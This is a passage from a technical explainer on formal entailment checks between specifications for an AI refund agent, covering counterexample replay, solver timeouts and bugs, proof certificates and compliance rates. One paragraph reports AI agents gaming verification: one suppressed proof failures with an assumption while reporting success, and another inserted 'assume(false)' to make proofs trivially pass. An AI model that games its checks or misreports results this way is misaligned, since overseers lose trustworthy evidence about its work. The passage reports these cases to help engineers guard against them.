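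The fault matters most in S2. Fisman and colleagues imagine a novice who wants to formalise "once the error signal is on, it stays on forever" and writes G(error → (error U error)). The formula "error U error" is true whenever the error signal is on, so the whole rule is true of every trace and every specification entails it.

Redundant parts are common in practice. Fisman and colleagues cite an earlier study of a real hardware block that found 9 redundant formulas in a set of 17. But redundancy can be deliberate. For example, a designer may keep the two clauses about "busy" separate because a later version will treat the two cases differently.

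### Specifications that an idle system meets

S1 can pass all these tests and still be satisfied by an agent that does nothing, because it allows refunds without requiring any. In *Is 'Implementation Implies Specification' Enough?*, Black (2000) raised this problem for hardware. Engineers usually prove that an implementation implies its specification, which shows that the implementation does only what is permitted, but not that it does anything. Black proposed splitting a correctness statement into a safety part, which is the usual implication, and a liveness part.

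For the refund agent, the liveness part would be a duty to pay. Suppose the shop's old specification is S2 plus the rule "the agent pays every valid claim of up to 100", and the new one is S1 plus "the agent pays every valid claim of up to 50 on a verified order". Comparing S1 with S2 returns "yes", but comparing the complete specifications returns "no", with an unpaid valid claim for 80 as the counterexample. Only the second comparison shows that the new limit, which protects the shop, also removes payments the customer was previously guaranteed.

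Copying the old duty into the new specification would not help, because S1 forbids a refund of 80 and the old duty may require it. No agent could meet both, so the specification would again be unimplementable.

### Replaying a counterexample

A counterexample is a claim about two formulas, and three steps connect it with the system.

1. Evaluate both specifications on the model, by hand or with a few lines of code. S1 must be true and S2 false.
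2. Recreate the situation in a simulator or a test copy of the system, with the same orders, amounts and earlier events.
3. Make the tool calls in the counterexample directly, without waiting for the agent to choose them.

The third step matters because the comparison covers every agent that meets S1, and the current agent may just tend not to make those calls. Repeated trials with a language model are a poor substitute, because a behaviour that never appears in 300 independent trials could still occur in 1% of runs.

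If the system refuses the calls, the counterexample belongs to the checked class but not to the real one. Some tools are designed to allow such false alarms. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a gate that allows an agent's tool call only with a proof that the contract will still hold. The proof has to cover a whole set of states, so the required statement can be false even when the call would not break the contract.

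The remedy is to find the fact that rules out the counterexample, add it to T and run the check again. Suppose S1 still limits each refund to 50, but S2 now allows no customer to receive more than 100 in a day.

- The first counterexample has three refunds of 50 on one order. An engineer replays it, and the payment tool rejects the second refund. The engineer adds "each order receives at most one refund" to T.
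- The second counterexample has three refunds of 50 on three orders by the same customer. This time the engineer looks through last year's records, finds no customer with more than two refunds in a day, and adds that as a fact.
- The third run returns "yes", since two refunds of at most 50 come to at most 100.

The proof is valid, but the "yes" is false. The payment tool enforces the first fact, but nothing enforces the second, which was assumed only for convenience. A replay would have shown the tool paying all three claims. The four searches in the table don't catch the mistake, because T is consistent and S1 allows refunds.

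The engineer can catch it by asking what would stop each new fact from being false. If nothing would, the engineer can make the fact true by having the gateway enforce a limit of two refunds per customer per day.

An AI system that runs this loop has the same incentive, and it is stronger if developers reward the system for a "yes". *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites an industrial report of a coding agent that used an assumption to suppress proof failures and still reported success. In another project, an AI model learned to insert "assume(false)", which makes the background theory T contradictory. Searching for a model of T exposes that contradiction, but it doesn't expose the addition of a plausible sentence about customers.

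### Timeouts and "unknown"

"Unknown" means that the tool found neither a proof nor a counterexample. Treating it as a "yes" is unjustified, and a "no" may block a harmless change.

No algorithm can decide every question about whole numbers with addition and multiplication, and *Quantifier Instantiations* (2025) notes that "for all" and "there is" can easily make a problem undecidable. A solver handles a rule about all customers by trying it on particular ones. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) explains that the solver returns "unknown" if it tries too few and runs out of time if it tries too many.

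The solver chooses instances by rules of thumb, so small changes to the input can affect the result. *Sundance* (2026), which presents a small solver for program verification, mentions that renaming a variable can make a proof fail. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) examined 60,000 query forms because logically equivalent versions of one query can take very different amounts of time to solve. A timeout can also come from a bug in the solver. *ELFuzz* (2025) found inputs that sent the solver cvc5 into an endless loop.

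When a solver gives no answer, the easiest response is to try another. In one category of the 2025 SMT solver competition, on quantified problems about arrays and whole numbers, cvc5 solved 1,229 of 1,249 problems and ran out of time on the other 20 (SMT-COMP, 2025). Another solver, SMTInterpol, left 242 unsolved, and neither solver gave a wrong answer.

If every solver fails, the question itself needs changing.

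The earlier check of refunds in euros and dollars used the equation d = r × e, with a rate r between 0.90 and 1.10. Products of two unknowns are hard for many solvers. Since refunds are never negative, the equation implies d ≤ 1.10 × e, which has only one unknown on the right. Replacing the equation with this inequality gives a weaker theory, which still implies that a refund of at most 90 euros is at most 99 dollars. By the carry-over rule, this "yes" also holds for the original theory, but a "no" from the weaker theory might only reflect the lost information.

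**A bound.** Bounded search, described earlier, can find a counterexample but proves an entailment only if the bound is large enough.

The user can split the query into cases, such as small and large refunds, so that the solver gets an easier problem each time. The user then has to run one more query to confirm that the cases cover everything. For example, "at most 50" and "at least 51" miss a refund of 50.50.

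A person or a language model can write a proof of the entailment in a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks it with a small kernel. If the attempt fails, we still don't know whether the entailment holds, as happened with the generated specifications.

Some solvers can give another kind of inconclusive answer. dReal, which handles difficult equations over the real numbers, can return "δ-sat". According to *LLM2Cert* (2026), this means that a slightly relaxed version of the problem has a solution, but the original may not. Such a solver may be unable to confirm that "amount ≤ 100" entails itself, because an amount of exactly 100 satisfies the relaxed forms of both "amount ≤ 100" and "amount > 100".

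### Bugs in solvers

A solver can also return a wrong answer. Researchers look for such bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) used language models to write programs that generate pieces of formulas, then put these pieces into the skeletons of formulas that had caused trouble before. They ran about ten million test formulas on Z3 and cvc5.

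They reported 45 bugs, of which the developers confirmed 43 and had fixed 40 by the time of writing. Most were crashes, which are at least easy to notice. In six, the solver returned a model that did not satisfy the formula, which step 1 of the replay would expose. The other four were soundness bugs, where two solvers gave opposite answers on whether a formula had a model. Most of the confirmed bugs affected only development versions, but three in Z3 had gone undetected for more than six years. Eleven involved new or solver-specific theories that earlier fuzzers could not test.

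Philipp found a dangerous bug in Z3's theory of finite sets. The formula requires B to be a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four elements. B = {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies it, but Z3 reported that there was no model. If such a formula expressed "S1 and not S2", say for rules about which tools an agent may use, the result would be a false "yes" to whether S1 entails S2. The developers were still fixing bugs of this kind in November 2026.

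Other verification tools have similar problems. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing led to fifty fixes in the verifier Frama-C and exposed soundness bugs in commercial equivalence checkers, which hardware companies rely on when approving chip designs.

For rules like the refund limits, which need only simple arithmetic, a wrong background fact is probably a much greater risk than a solver bug. Running two unrelated solvers is still an easy precaution.

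### Proof certificates

A stronger precaution is to have the solver output a proof, called a certificate, for a small independent program to check. Take the refund rules in two currencies, with a rate of 1.08. The solver claims that these three statements contradict one another:

- e ≤ 90
- d = 1.08 × e
- d > 100

Following the certificate, the checker multiplies the first statement by 1.08 and combines it with the other two. This gives 100 < d ≤ 97.20, which is impossible. Finding the right multipliers for hundreds of inequalities may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

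Certificates are routine for SAT solvers, which handle formulas built only from true-or-false variables. The rules in the SAT Competition's *Output Format* require every solver in the main track to output proofs, and the organisers supply checkers that have themselves been proved correct. SMT solvers are further behind. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, list five tracks, including one that validates models, but none for proofs. (An earlier competition had an exhibition track for them.)

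Usable proof checkers exist. *Lean-SMT* (2025) replays cvc5's proofs in Lean, and in its evaluation a faster checker, Ethos, verified 98% of the proofs. *PICID* (2025) describes a neural-network verifier that sends its certificates to a checker named Carcara. The paper acknowledges that nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is much smaller than the verifier it checks.

Philipp had AI agents write checkers for several kinds of solver, together with machine-checked proofs that the checkers are sound. The checkers certified all 3,726 queries from 20 program packages in about the same time as the original verification took. The packages were Philipp's own, and the SMT checkers accept only the kinds of formula that one verifier produces, so the result does not show how often certification would succeed elsewhere.

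The same work shows how certificates can fail. One widely used checker allowed a final step with no justification, and so accepted a proof that a satisfiable formula had no model. In another case, the proof was correct but was for a different problem. Scripts for SMT solvers can add statements temporarily and withdraw them before the next query, but the Sundance solver ignored the withdrawals.

An entailment check could easily run into this. A script that compares S1 and S2 in both directions first asserts "S1 and not S2", withdraws it, and then asserts "S2 and not S1". A solver that ignores the withdrawal ends up with both S2 and "not S2", so it would report that the second entailment holds, whether or not it does, and supply a valid proof of the contradiction. The proof checker therefore has to read the original script, as Philipp's does. Even then, a certificate covers only the formula,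 so it won't reveal a faulty vocabulary mapping or a false fact in T.

### When a system meets S1 in most runs

Language-model agents rarely satisfy a specification in every run, but an entailment is still useful because it applies to each run separately. If S1 entails S2 and 99% of runs satisfy S1, then at least 99% satisfy S2. The share that satisfies S2 may be higher, because a run can violate S1 and still satisfy S2.

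Sometimes S2 follows from two specifications together but from neither alone. The daily limit of 100, for example, follows from A, "each refund is at most 50", and B, "a customer gets at most two refunds a day". Suppose that a run is one customer's day, and that A and B each hold in 99% of runs. Then at most 2% of runs break A or B, so S2 holds in at least 98%. Adams and Levine state the general rule that the probability that a conclusion is false cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that its premises are false. Background facts count as premises too, so the sum must include the share of runs in which each of them fails.

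How much better than 98% the result is depends on whether A and B fail in the same runs.

| Failures of A and B | Both hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| never in the same run | 98% | 100% |
| independent | 98.01% | 99.99% |
| always in the same run | 99% | 99% |

The guaranteed figure is therefore 98% if S2 needs both and 99% if either is enough. The second case arises when one agent reviews another's work, and the figure would rise to 99.99% if the two agents failed independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested for independence in 18,000 tasks that one agent handed over to another. When both agents ran on the same language model, they failed together in 90% of the tasks in which either failed. With that much overlap and a failure rate of 1% each, both would fail in about 0.95% of runs, compared with 0.01% under independence. Using a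 different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of specifications grows. If four specifications each hold in 75% of runs, their failures could together cover every run, so the guaranteed share of runs in which all four hold is zero. Longer runs also weaken the guarantee. If an agent handles 99% of requests correctly and each run has 20 requests, the guaranteed share of fully correct runs is 80%.

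Measured rates also have a margin of error. If 99 of 100 sampled runs satisfy S1, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 95%, and any rate inferred for S2 from the entailment is subject to the same uncertainty.

All these figures hold only for the measured distribution of runs. *ScenicProver* (2025), a verification framework for systems with learned components, explicitly defines the probability of satisfying a contract relative to a distribution over traces. It also counts a trace as satisfying the contract when the contract's assumption is false, so a high satisfaction rate can be partly vacuous.

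S1 shows how misleading such a rate can be. Suppose the agent issues refunds in only 2% of its runs, and half of those refunds break the rule. S1 then holds in 99% of runs, because the agent pays nothing in the other 98%. If refunds rise to 30% of runs after a holiday sale and half still break the rule, compliance drops to 85%. Measuring only the runs with a refund gives 50% in both cases. A customer who discovers which requests the agent gets wrong can send only those, and compliance in that customer's runs may be close to zero.
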